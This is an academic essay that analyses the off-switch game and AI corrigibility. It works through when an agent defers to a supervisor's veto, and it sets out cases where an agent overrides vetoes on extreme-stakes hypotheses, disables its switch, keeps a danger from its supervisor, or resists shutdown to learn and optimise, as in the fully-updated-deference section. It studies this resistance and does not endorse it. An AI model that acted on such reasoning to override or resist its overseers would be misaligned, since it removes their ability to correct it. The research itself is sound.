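**A possible enormous gain.** If spraying has a one-in-a-million chance of averting a famine, G/H is 201, and the agent sprays without asking. Deferring would be worth 0.99 × 1,005 − 0.01 × 5 = 994.9, which is 5.1 less than acting. The agent switches from deferring to acting when G/H reaches 99. With H at 5, G must be 495, and the famine hypothesis must contribute 490 of that. At a probability of one in a million, the stakes must therefore be 4.9 × 10⁸.

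Asking first and deciding afterwards would not change what the agent does. Suppose it asks and the supervisor says no. The ordinary part of the plan then has a 99% chance of being worth −10 and an expected value of −9.8. The probability that spraying would avert a famine falls from one in a million to one in 50 million, because the supervisor would rarely veto a plan that would avert one. But averting a famine is worth 10⁹, so even that small probability adds 20, and the expected value of spraying after a no is about 10.2.

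Little of the usual explanation for disobedience applies here. The agent is unsure of its plan, since it thinks the spray is as likely to do harm as good, and the supervisor is reliable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives two conditions for deference in the off-switch game: the agent's uncertainty must be calibrated, and the human's interventions must be rational enough to be informative. An agent could meet both conditions and still override the supervisor in this example.

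The example also shows that the earlier finding, that a more uncertain robot has more reason to defer, does not always hold. The famine hypothesis raises the standard deviation of U from 10 to about a million, so the agent is far more uncertain by the usual measure. For a bell-shaped belief with a fixed average, that much spread would bring G/H close to 1, in the middle of the range. Here all the added spread is on one side, so it pushes G/H out of the range.

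If the hypothesis is that the spray would cause a famine, the agent switches itself off. It would not spray even if the supervisor told it to, because a one-in-50-million chance of famine would remain after approval, and the expected harm outweighs the likely benefit of 9.8. An agent that fails in this way is less alarming than one that overrides people, but it still isn't deferring to them. An agent that can come up with enough hypotheses would find one like this for almost any plan, and so would almost never act.

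Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, uses a similar mechanism to argue that shutting down a dangerous agent may be easier than many people fear. He is replying to the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose theorem implies that an agent that meets certain conditions will try to prevent its shutdown whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. Thorstad objects that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request is a credible sign that something terrible may happen if the agent continues. The agent should therefore assign higher probabilities to rare catastrophes, and because catastrophes are so bad, many agents would then want to be shut down.

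In the example, a veto nearly doubles the probability that the spray would cause a famine. But the agent that takes this possibility seriously was going to switch itself off anyway. The agent that hopes to avert a famine also updates in the direction Thorstad describes, and it still sprays. So his argument works for agents whose extreme-stakes hypotheses are about the danger of going ahead, but for agents whose hypotheses are about the value of the plan or the danger of being off, it works only if the request is strong enough evidence.

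Thorstad suggests letting people express how worried they are, which would make some requests stronger evidence. If people issue an emphatic veto for 99% of bad plans but only 0.01% of good ones, the upper end of the range rises from 99 to 9,900, and the agent in the example, whose G/H is 201, defers again. It would stop deferring if the stakes under the famine hypothesis reached about 5 × 10¹⁰.

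If the agent gives the same probability to averting a famine as to causing one, the advantage of deferring over the alternatives rises from 4.9 without either hypothesis to 984.9 with both, because the supervisor's judgment matters far more when the stakes are this high. The two probabilities need not be equal. If the chance of averting a famine stays at one in a million, the agent defers as long as the chance of causing one is between about one in 200 million and one in 10,000.

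Extreme stakes are therefore compatible with deference if they are roughly balanced. But it is hard to be confident that they will be, because the stakes in such hypotheses can differ by many orders of magnitude, and a range from 1/99 to 99 covers only about four. If the possible harm is 10¹² instead of 10⁹ and the probabilities are equal, G/H is about 1/1,000 and the agent switches off.

### Misleading signals and the agent's prior

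Some wrongful vetoes happen because the agent receives a misleading signal from the human. Neth's first example is a noisy line on which Rob sometimes mistakes a yes for a no. Engineers might fix the line, but Alice might also lie about what she wants, deceive herself, or give a false answer for strategic reasons. An advanced agent would plausibly give all of these possibilities some probability. Designers could try to build an agent that ignores them, but Neth doubts that anyone would use it for important work, since many tasks require an accurate picture of human psychology. His example is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray each other.

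Neth points out that one can construct a similar example for any error rate above zero by making Rob more confident that Alice would like the room. This answers the objection that an error rate above 1.2% may seem pessimistic for a simple question about a hotel. Greater confidence lowers H, which raises G/H past any fixed limit. An extreme-stakes hypothesis raises G/H by increasing G instead. The agent can then remain as unsure as before about whether the plan will do good, so a designer who checked only that the agent was unsure of its plans would miss the problem.

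Writing a reward function that captures what people want is very hard, and Neth doubts that the off-switch game makes this problem less urgent, as it had seemed to. An agent that always deferred would let people correct it even if its designers had described people's preferences badly. But if signals can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and the right prior is presumably as hard to specify as the right reward function. The agent still has an incentive to listen, but Neth finds little comfort in that.

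Extreme-stakes hypotheses make his point more serious. A designer could test an agent's prior over ordinary preferences by watching how it behaves in ordinary situations. But in the famine example, whether the agent defers depends on a probability of one in a million, which makes almost no difference to the agent's predictions. Milli and colleagues note that a robot that maximises expected reward might not follow even the first order it receives, because one can construct a prior under which the order looks like a mistake. Including a hypothesis with a tiny probability and enormous stakes is an easy way to construct such a prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers can use what they know about human utilities to build priors that favour deferring, and calls this especially important when the stakes are high.

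Neth argues that even if such failures are rare, a single one could be catastrophic when the agent can change the world irreversibly. In an example he borrows from Russell, Rob has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If Rob is quite confident in the plan and thinks that asking people might get it a misleading answer, it goes ahead without asking. Neth also sees no good reason to expect failures to be extremely rare, given how often people misreport what they want.

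### Infinite expectations

De Blanc's theorems raised the possibility that G or H is infinite, even if the stakes under each hypothesis are finite. If only G is infinite, G/H lies above any range with a finite upper limit. But what the agent should do depends on how it compares its options.

The agent might compare the total expected values of acting and deferring. If G is infinite and H is finite, both are infinite, even if the supervisor wrongly vetoes 99% of good plans. The agent then has no preference between acting and deferring. The incentive to defer is the difference between the two values, infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

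Alternatively, the agent might take the difference between two options under each hypothesis and then add up the differences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a formula for the incentive in both forms, which agree when every sum is finite but not when G is infinite. With a perfect human, acting and deferring differ only in the bad cases, and those differences add up to H, so deferring is better by a finite amount. But if the human wrongly vetoes any fraction of good plans, even one in a trillion, the vetoed gains add up to infinity, and acting is infinitely better by this method.

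If the expected harm H is infinite and the expected gain G is finite, acting has an expected value of negative infinity. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth G, so it is still the best choice. But if there is any chance that the human will approve a harmful action, deferring also has an expected value of negative infinity, so the agent switches itself off.

If the expected gains and losses from acting are both infinite, the value of acting is undefined. The agent still has a reason to defer to a perfect human, because it can compare its options case by case without calculating expected values. If the human sometimes blocks good actions and sometimes allows bad ones, the value of deferring is also undefined. The agent then has one option worth 0 and two with undefined values, so expected utility theory cannot rank them.

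The general results about learning and obedience don't help here, because Neth states Good's theorem for finitely many states of the world, and Milli and colleagues assume that rewards are bounded. A real agent would avoid infinite sums by considering only finitely many hypotheses. But each one it added could move G/H out of the range in either direction or back into it, so whether the agent deferred might depend on how long it had been thinking.

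### Whether the agent is right to override

In the famine example, the agent overrides the supervisor because it expects this to be better for people. If its probabilities are sound, people lose 5.1 units of expected value each time it is forbidden to do so. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that acts on its average estimate of human preferences, given all its evidence, does at least as well in each round as a robot that obeys every order, and does better overall unless the two always choose the same action. Neth grants that Rob acts rationally in a sense when it books the room without asking, and that this looks acceptable to an outsider if Rob's prior is reasonable.

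The proof seems right, but its condition is very hard to check. In 49.5% of decisions like the one about the spray, overriding loses 10 units that a correct veto would have saved. In 0.5%, it gains 10 by avoiding a wrongful veto of an ordinary good plan. The agent's case for overriding depends on the one decision in 100 million in which the spray would avert a famine and the supervisor would have stopped it. Over a million such decisions, there is a 99% chance that this never happens, in which case the overriding agent does about 4.9 million units worse than one that defers. Its record would almost certainly look terrible whether or not its probabilities were sound, so the record would be little help in checking them.

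The conclusion is also sensitive to the exact probability. At stakes of 10⁹, the agent should override if the true probability is one in a million but defer if it is one in 2.1 million. An agent or its designers would struggle to justify such precision about something nobody has observed.

The higher the stakes, the less precise the agent's probability needs to be to justify overriding. If averting the famine is worth 10¹², the agent could overestimate its probability two-thousandfold and still be right to override. Doubt about the agent's probability also gives the designer little reason to prevent the override. If the probability is sound, overriding is worth about 10,000 more than deferring, and if the hypothesis is false, overriding loses about 4.9. A designer who maximised expected value would therefore let the agent override even if they were only 0.1% confident in its probability.

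The choice to defer changes if the agent might be wrong about whether an extreme outcome is good or bad. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that the −50 looks like 54. The robot doesn't know that this error is possible. In the 5% of games where the risky action is bad and the robot has the faulty function, it takes that action and ignores the human's instruction to shut down. These games reduce the average result by 2.5, and no game can yield more than 2, so the average cannot be positive whatever the human does.

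Suppose the crop agent has made the same mistake, and its one-in-a-million chance of averting a famine is really a chance of causing one. Spraying is then worth −1,000 and deferring is worth −5.1, so overriding loses 994.9, almost 200 times what it gains if the agent has the direction right. Deferring is therefore better if the chance of such a mistake is above about 0.5%. Larger stakes increase the possible loss along with the possible gain, so this threshold doesn't vanish. It rises toward 1%, or a/(1 − b + a) in general. An agent that took the possibility of this mistake into account would have a large term in H as well as in G, and would defer by its own calculation, as it does in the last row of the table.

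This suggests that an agent with a sound posterior would override people less often than the argument from extreme gains implies. But an agent's posterior can include doubt about its reward function only if the agent is able to doubt that function, and Carey's robot is not. Carey argues that some such error is realistic because designers will have to rely on approximations when they build an agent's beliefs. He adds that people need a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the agent having an error-free prior and reward function. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one.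 They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

Some hypotheses leave little doubt about whether the outcome would be good or bad. For example, the crop agent might give a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that switching it off would make the dams fail and cause a flood. If the hypothesis is true, a supervisor who presses the switch is making a terrible mistake and would want the agent to stop her, but if it is false, an agent that disables its switch does so for nothing. The supervisor would probably want to check the dams before either of them acted, but an agent that has already decided to override her has no need to tell her about the danger.

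## Whether human error shrinks as the stakes grow

In the calculations with a fallible supervisor, her error rate stayed at 1% whether 10 units or a billion were at stake. But people usually take more care over decisions that matter more. If their errors become rare enough as the stakes rise, even an enormous possible gain gives an agent no reason to override them. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the off-switch game to humans who make mistakes, they assumed that errors become rarer as the stakes rise.

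### The noisily rational human

A *noisily rational* human allows an action of value U with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. If U is zero she might as well toss a coin. As U rises above zero, the probability that she allows the action approaches 1, and as U falls below zero, it approaches 0. With β close to zero she is almost perfectly rational, and with a very large β her answer hardly depends on U.

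Suppose the crop agent's supervisor errs 1% of the time when 10 units are at stake, which makes β about 2.2. She then errs about once in 10,000 decisions when 20 units are at stake, and each additional 10 units makes her errors about 99 times rarer.

Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the robot's incentive to defer when its belief about U is normal (bell-shaped), with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

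incentive to defer = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is the rate at which that probability rises with U, and E is the average over the robot's belief. C is a correction, where the human does the opposite of what the robot would have done by itself. The formula comes from an identity for normal variables, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)].

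The term |μ| Pr(C) is what the robot would lose if the switch were triggered at random as often as the human corrects it. The other term is what the robot gains because her answers depend on U. If a plan has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, the crop agent's supervisor vetoes it about 17.6% of the time. The agent would lose about 1.8 if those vetoes were random, but it gains about 2.4 because they depend on U, so the incentive to defer is about 0.6.

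The theorem covers many patterns of human error, but only when the agent's beliefs are normally distributed. A posterior that includes an extreme-stakes hypothesis is not normal, so it needs a separate calculation.

### A limit on the loss from errors

Let x be the size of U. The noisily rational human errs with probability 1/(1 + exp(x/β)), so her errors cost x/(1 + exp(x/β)) on average. This is small when x is small, because little is at stake, and also when x is large, because she almost never errs. To find the maximum, set the derivative to zero, which gives

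exp(x/β) × (x/β − 1) = 1

The solution is x ≈ 1.28β. At that point she errs about 22% of the time, and the expected loss is about 0.28β.

No value of U produces an expected loss above 0.28β, so the average loss over any posterior, L, can't exceed 0.28β either. Deferring to a perfect human is worth G, so deferring to this one is worth G − L. That is better than acting by H − L and better than switching off by G − L, so the incentive to defer is min(G, H) − L. Deferring is therefore best whenever G and H both exceed about 0.28β.

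For the crop agent's supervisor, 0.28β is about 0.6. The spray equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 has G and H of 5, and L is 1% of 10, or 0.1, so the incentive to defer is 4.9. The one-in-a-million chance of averting a famine, with U at 10⁹, raises G to 1,005 but leaves the incentive to defer at 4.9. The probability that this supervisor would veto a plan that averts a famine starts with about 200 million zeros after the decimal point. Stakes of 10¹² would make no difference, and neither would a chance of causing a famine. Even if G were infinite, an agent that compared its options case by case would find deferring better than acting by the finite amount H − L.

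The model rules out the danger from extreme stakes by assumption. An agent that believes the model will treat a single "no" from its supervisor as almost conclusive evidence that the spray would not avert a famine. Few people would draw that conclusion from one answer.

### Errors with a floor

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a very simple kind of suboptimality, in which a person occasionally chooses wrongly in unimportant situations. It doesn't fit their example of the toddler in the self-driving car. They think the toddler is unreliable because she could hardly understand what was wrong with the car's driving, and a more serious fault would not help her understand it. Suppose she chose wrongly 40% of the time with 10 units at stake. According to the formula, she would err only about once in 400 quadrillion decisions with 1,000 units at stake, so a car that used the formula would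 rely on her to stop it before a crash.

At stakes of x, the expected loss is x times the error rate, so it stays bounded only if the error rate falls at least as fast as 1/x, which is slower than exponential decay. A supervisor who errs 1% of the time at stakes of 10 would have to err no more than once in 10 billion decisions at stakes of a billion. If her error rate fell only as 1/√x, it would be one in a million at stakes of a billion. That is low enough for the agent in the famine example to defer, but the expected loss would keep growing with the stakes, and the agent would override her once they passed about 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

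An error rate has a *floor* if it never drops below some positive number, however much is at stake. The expected loss then eventually grows in proportion to the stakes. With a floor of one in 100,000, the agent in the famine example would override its supervisor at stakes above about 4.9 × 10¹¹.

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) note in *Cognitive Biases* that there is little evidence on how very large incentives affect people's errors. They gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks that tested for four well-known biases, including anchoring and base-rate neglect. Some students received no performance pay, some received standard laboratory payments, and some could earn 100 times as much, which was more than a month's income. Students offered the highest payments took 40% longer to respond but did only slightly better or no better at all. Under the noisily rational model, a hundredfold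 increase in the stakes would have eliminated almost every error, as in the toddler's case. Many students could not work out the correct answers to these tasks, so the result is little evidence of how often people would veto something they clearly want. It does suggest that extra effort won't correct a mistake in someone's reasoning.

The difficulty of a choice also depends on more than the amount at stake. In the experiments in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people's errors depended on the difference in value between two options relative to how dissimilar the options were. In the experiment where the researchers set the values, this held even after they controlled for the exact difference in value. A supervisor might therefore need a different β for each decision. A plan that could avert a famine but would also change a region's soil, insects and farms might be harder to judge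 than a small plan, despite the higher stakes.

The choice of units causes another problem, because β is measured in units of utility. If a designer multiplies the utilities under one hypothesis by a million and keeps β the same, the model implies that people would choose far more reliably under that hypothesis, even though nothing about them has changed. An arbitrary choice of scale for a hypothesis about what people value can therefore determine both how much is at stake and how careful the agent expects people to be.

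Even a small probability that human error has a floor can affect an agent's choice. Suppose the agent is 99.9% confident that its supervisor is noisily rational, and assigns the remaining 0.1% to the possibility that she errs 1% of the time at any stakes. Its overall probability that she errs can then never fall below 0.1% of 1%, or one in 100,000. The agent could rule out a floor only if it were certain that errors keep shrinking at stakes nobody has ever faced.

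### Other models of human error

Wängberg and colleagues reject both the normal beliefs and the noisily rational human as typically unrealistic. Their human is *p-rational*: she picks the better option with probability p and the worse one otherwise. She is mathematically equivalent to a rational person who has the right utility function with probability p and its exact opposite with probability 1 − p. Since p does not depend on the stakes, her error rate stays at 1 − p however high they are. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, use the same kind of human in a game with two robots. They argue that a person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world and will simply choose among the options it offers.

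Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that it is unrealistic for a person to minimise her own utility. In their model, people make mistakes because they can't distinguish options of similar value. The human perceives each option's utility with a normally distributed random error, and its standard deviation σ measures her *limit of discernibility*. She chooses almost at random when the difference in utility is small compared with σ, and almost always correctly when it is large. As with the noisily rational human, her expected loss is bounded, here at about 0.24σ, so extreme stakes cause no trouble in this model either.

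Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who may answer that she cannot tell the options apart when their utilities differ by σ or less. With such a human, a robot that is certain of her utilities does worse by deferring only when the difference is that small.

The objection to the p-rational human is reasonable for ordinary slips. But if someone has convinced the supervisor that a life-saving spray is poison, she will oppose it whenever the agent proposes it, much as if she wanted the opposite of what is good for her.

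Benavoli and colleagues also describe a source of apparent error that higher stakes would not remove. A person may have several conflicting utility functions, and if forced to choose between options she finds incomparable, she may choose differently on different occasions. To the robot, this looks like irrationality. If a plan is a billion units better than doing nothing by one of her standards and a billion units worse by another, multiplying both numbers by 1,000 would leave her just as torn.

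### What the human can know

Noisy rationality and the limit of discernibility both make the human's answer depend on the true value of U. Whether that is plausible depends on what the extreme-stakes hypothesis is about.

The claim that human error shrinks as the stakes grow is most plausible for hypotheses about people's present preferences. The more people value wild bees, the less likely they are to approve a plan that would wipe them out. Errors unrelated to their judgment, such as a misheard answer or a forged message, would remain. The overall error rate would probably fall quickly as the stakes rose and then level off at a low rate.

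Both models fail for facts that people don't know. Suppose the spray would avert a famine by stopping a blight that the supervisor has never heard of. She judges the plan by how it looks to her, so if it looks good half the time, she vetoes it half the time, whether or not there is a blight. Her wrongful veto rate in this case is 50%, and it would be the same if a thousand times as many lives depended on the plan, because she can't take more care over a danger she doesn't know about.

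Human error rates can be even higher under hypotheses about reflective values. In the insect example, nearly everyone would approve the plan today. They might answer differently after years of thought, but a request for approval does not give them that time.

Let q be the probability that the supervisor vetoes the crop agent's spray if it would avert a famine. Let V be the amount that the famine hypothesis adds to G, which is the hypothesis's probability times its stakes. Deferring loses qV. For the ordinary part of the plan, deferring is better than acting by 4.9, so the agent defers only if qV is below 4.9. The table gives the resulting limits when the probability of averting a famine is one in a million.

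| The supervisor, if the spray would avert a famine | q | Stakes above which the agent overrides her |
|---|---|---|
| Is noisily rational, with β of about 2.2 | Practically 0 | None |
| Vetoes it once in 100,000 times | 0.00001 | 4.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Vetoes it 1% of the time | 0.01 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Does not know about the blight | 0.5 | 9.8 × 10⁶ |
| Always vetoes it | 1 | 4.9 × 10⁶ |

The agent stops deferring at stakes 50 times lower if its supervisor doesn't know about the blight than if she knows about it and errs 1% of the time. The same limits apply to a hidden danger if q is the probability that she approves the plan, except that the agent switches itself off when it stops deferring.

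### When the agent knows something the human does not

The obvious remedy is for the agent to tell the supervisor about the blight. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, provide a way to analyse this. Their human and AI assistant want the same thing and start from the same prior, but each sees only part of the situation. In one example, a computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which only the human knows. An assistant has written code to delete some files, and only the assistant knows whether this is legacy code, made for version 1.0, or modern code, made for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

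| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So under the best strategy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the human, even though she is perfectly rational.

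With extreme stakes, the assistant's incentive to bypass the human can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that on version 1.0 legacy code is worth S and modern code −S. If the assistant always asks, a human on version 1.0 doesn't know which kind of code she is approving, so her average payoff is 0 whatever she answers, and the expected payoff of the game is still 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking, the expected payoff is (S − 1 + 5)/4, which is higher by S/4. The expected loss from asking therefore grows in proportion to the stakes, even though the human makes no errors of judgment.

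If the assistant could tell the human which code it had written, she could approve exactly the good cases. The expected payoff in the original game would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, higher than under either of the other strategies. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if an assistant can communicate everything it has observed, it always defers under some optimal strategy. Limited communication doesn't guarantee this and can even make the assistant defer less. Giving the human more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks for approval when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it is best for the assistant to run one type of code without asking.

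The crop agent could solve its problem by communicating if it had seen the blight under a microscope and could show the supervisor the slide. But an extreme-stakes hypothesis often comes from the agent's prior rather than from an observation. After hearing the agent's reasons, the supervisor may still think the chance of averting a famine is one in a billion, while the agent thinks it is one in a million. Garber and colleagues leave the case of different priors to future work. If the two shared a prior and both maximised expected value, the supervisor would approve the spray once she had heard about the blight, and the agent would lose nothing by asking.

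### Repeated and correlated vetoes

Several vetoes might outweigh an extreme-stakes hypothesis even if one cannot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated exchanges between human and robot to future work, but Bayes' rule is enough to work out a simple case. Suppose several supervisors each judge the plan, and each errs 1% of the time, independently of the others and whatever the stakes. Each veto is then 99 times as likely if the plan is bad as if it is good, so it divides G/H by 99. If G/H starts at 10¹², six vetoes reduce it to about 1.06, and the agent still slightly favors the plan. A seventh reduces it to about 0.01, and the agent gives up the plan.

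A designer could use this to build a panel that such an agent would defer to. If seven people vote and only a unanimous veto stops the plan, the probability that they wrongly stop a good plan is 10⁻¹⁴, so the agent has reason to defer. But about 7% of bad plans would get through. If a majority of the seven could stop the plan, the agent would defer only for G/H up to about three million. A majority-vote panel would need 15 people for the agent to defer at a G/H of 10¹².

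These numbers assume that people's errors are independent, but people who read the same newspapers and learned from the same textbooks will often make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that everyone would veto a good plan every time, perhaps because they all believe a false rumour about it, and that their errors are otherwise independent, as before. One veto then divides G/H by about 90, two divide it by 891 and three by 969. No number of vetoes can divide it by more than 1,000, because any number of vetoes is at least one-thousandth as likely for a good plan as for a bad one. If G/H starts at 10¹², it will therefore never fall below 10⁹, however many people veto the plan.

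To stop that agent, the chance of a shared error would have to be below about one in a trillion. Engineers who assess the risks of nuclear power plants are reluctant to claim anything close to that. In *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2005) suggest a minimum of about one in 100,000 for the combined probability of all the human errors in an accident sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower one. They suggest this because other causes of failure, such as a heart attack, are hard to rule out. The minimum is a rule for analysts and not a measured error rate, but an agent that followed it would never let vetoes divide G/H by more than 100,000.

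### Hypotheses that predict the veto

In the famine example, a veto made the famine hypothesis 50 times less probable because the supervisor would rarely veto a plan that averts a famine. If she doesn't know about the blight, she is as likely to veto the plan with the blight as without it, so the probability stays at one in a million. The hypothesis could also be that the spray would avert a famine but people will refuse it. A veto is then certain if the hypothesis is true, while the agent otherwise expects one about half the time, so a veto raises the probability to two in a million.

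Such a hypothesis can be realistic. Farmers who lost a harvest to an earlier pesticide might refuse every new one, including the one that would save them. The hypothesis must be less probable than the claim that the spray would avert a famine, because it adds a claim about how people will respond. But the added claim lowers its probability only once, while each independent veto makes the version in which people recognise a good plan 100 times less probable relative to the version in which they refuse it. If the version with the refusal starts out 1,000 times less probable, it is the more probable of the two after two vetoes. After many vetoes, almost all the probability that the agent still gives to averting a famine will belong to hypotheses under which people's objections are not evidence against the plan.

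People can weaken some of these hypotheses by explaining their answer. If the agent thinks they refuse because they don't know about the blight, it can tell them, and if they still refuse, that counts against the hypothesis. This doesn't work against the hypothesis that they will refuse whatever they hear, because that hypothesis predicts both refusals. The agent would need evidence that does not come from anyone's approval, such as a trial plot where it can see whether the spray stops the blight.

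## The objection from fully updated deference

The case for deference rests on people knowing something about their preferences that the agent doesn't. An agent that can run its own trials may eventually have little left to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. A *fully updated agent* expects to find no more evidence worth gathering about what it should value, so it has no use for a human veto as a source of information. According to the objection, an agent that expects to reach this state already has a reason to resist being switched off.

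Scott Alexander explained the argument on his blog in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), and published a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. The *assistance games* in the title are a family of models, including the off-switch game, in which an AI tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer.

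### From deference to resistance

Suppose an agent thinks that one of three utility functions describes what people want, and gives each a probability of one third. Each function gives 100 to its own best outcome and 0 to the best outcomes of the other two. If the agent picks one function and optimises it, it expects 100/3, or about 33. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want without it. They are less capable than the agent, so they will reach only 60, but they will do so whichever function is correct. If these are its only options, the agent prefers to be switched off.

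That preference depends on two premises. The first is that no single outcome is close to the best under all three functions. If one were, the agent could bring it about and would need no guidance. The second is that people's own choices score fairly well under the correct function, whichever it is.

Yudkowsky adds that the agent can find out which function is correct while it stays on. This is hard to deny if people's choices score well under the correct function, because the agent can watch those choices or ask people what they want. He also adds that a capable agent that knows the correct function will score higher under it than people can on their own. The agent then has a third option, which is to refuse to be switched off, learn what people want, and optimise that. If delays and mistakes during learning lose 5 units, this option is worth 95, which is more than 60, so the agent resists.

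Learning does not have to be reliable for this to work. If the agent identifies the correct function with probability p and otherwise scores nothing, the expected value of staying on is 100p − 5, which is more than 60 when p is above 65%.

Giving the agent more hypotheses doesn't help much either. With 1,000 equally likely functions, a guess is worth only 0.1, so shutting down looks far better than guessing. But ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one function in 1,000, so staying on to learn is still worth nearly as much as before.

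The agent can accept correction of its plans while resisting shutdown. Suppose it has started to optimise one of the three functions and sees people rush to the switch. It concludes that this function is probably wrong and drops it. With two functions left, a guess is worth 50, shutting down is worth 60, and staying on to learn is still worth 95. Learning from the people's reaction therefore doesn't mean the agent should let them press the switch.

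The figure of 60 may be too low, because people who switch off one AI system would probably build another, perhaps a repaired version. If the agent expected its successor to reach 97, it would accept the shutdown. But the agent would judge the successor by its own hypotheses. If people wanted to change how the agent learns about values, it would expect the repaired version to settle on the wrong function. It would therefore resist the repairs that people would most need to make if its way of learning were faulty.

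### Resistance before the learning is done

The agent in this example hasn't learned anything yet. It is as uncertain as an agent that would let people switch it off, and differs only in having one more option, which it loses if people switch it off. It therefore has to resist now to learn later. Benavoli and colleagues mention a related observation by Thornley, that once the model includes time, an agent may accept a loss now to maximise its expected utility in the future. Here the agent would give up as much as 35 units to keep the switch from working.

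The problem is worse for a rational agent that updates by conditionalization, because it cannot expect to change its mind in a direction it can predict. If it can already tell that it would want to act without interference after seeing all the evidence, it has the same reason to avoid interference now. Uncertainty about values would then not secure even an initial period of deference, unless the agent failed to think ahead or was too weak to resist.

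### Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve

A designer might try to remove the third option by making the agent believe it can never find out which function is correct, but this also removes the reason to defer. People can reach 60 under each of the three functions only if they would act differently depending on which one is correct, and in that case the agent could learn the answer by watching them. If they would do the same thing in every case, their plan can average no more than about 33, as long as effort spent on one function achieves nothing for the other two. The agent could carry out that plan at least as well by itself.

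Suppose instead that nothing the agent could observe, including what people do, is evidence about which function is correct. The agent then treats its remaining uncertainty as settled and maximises the average of the three functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this is true of planning under uncertainty in general. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* does not find fully updated deference a very compelling objection, but agrees that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is information left to gain.

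The off-switch game avoids this dilemma because the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information, whereas real people also reveal their values when they talk, write, vote and shop.

### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

Alexander illustrates the argument with an agent that has three hypotheses about what people want: a universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. People's actual values are not on the list. When they try to shut the agent down, it asks for their favourite colour. They say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

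Russell objected that this agent is certain of something false. In his proposal, an agent starts from a weak prior, which rules out very little, and converges gradually with evidence. It could become certain that people want paperclips or staples only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every other possibility. As long as it can still learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

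Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops exploring when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and it can foresee this point and defend itself in advance. It then maximises the average of the utility functions it still thinks possible. MIRI worries that under any learning rule anyone knows how to state, this average would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

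A broad prior deals with the paperclip example because it gives people's real values some probability, but it does not guarantee that evidence will favour those values. If people avoid a food, the agent may be unable to tell whether they dislike it or falsely believe it is poisonous. Evidence cannot separate hypotheses that predict exactly the same behaviour, so the prior determines how much each counts in the final average. Yudkowsky's claim that the average would be disastrous under every known rule is much stronger, and he gave no argument for it in the exchange.

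Russell also appealed to the off-switch game. Doing nothing and continuing to observe is an action, so the agent can propose it and let people say no. He argued that the agent would rather ask than act unless it was certain of the answer. He saw no problem with the agent continuing to observe if this is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, for instance because the agent is blocking a railway line, the agent has the usual reason to ask.

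Suppose the action proposed in the game is to stay on to learn and then optimise. This is worth 95 and being off is worth 60, so U is 35 under each of the three functions. Because U is never negative, the expected harm H is zero and the agent has no reason to ask. If it thinks that people wrongly veto 1% of good plans, asking lowers its expected payoff by 0.35. If they do veto this plan, the agent will conclude that they have made a mistake rather than that staying on would be bad.

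Now suppose the agent gives a probability r to the possibility that none of the three functions is right, and that it would leave people with nothing by optimising one of them. Staying on is worth −60 in that case, so H is 60r and G is 35(1 − r). If people err 1% of the time in each direction, the agent defers when

0.99 × 60r > 0.01 × 35(1 − r)

which holds when r is above about 0.6%. A modest doubt about its own hypotheses would therefore make the agent accept a shutdown, as Russell expects.

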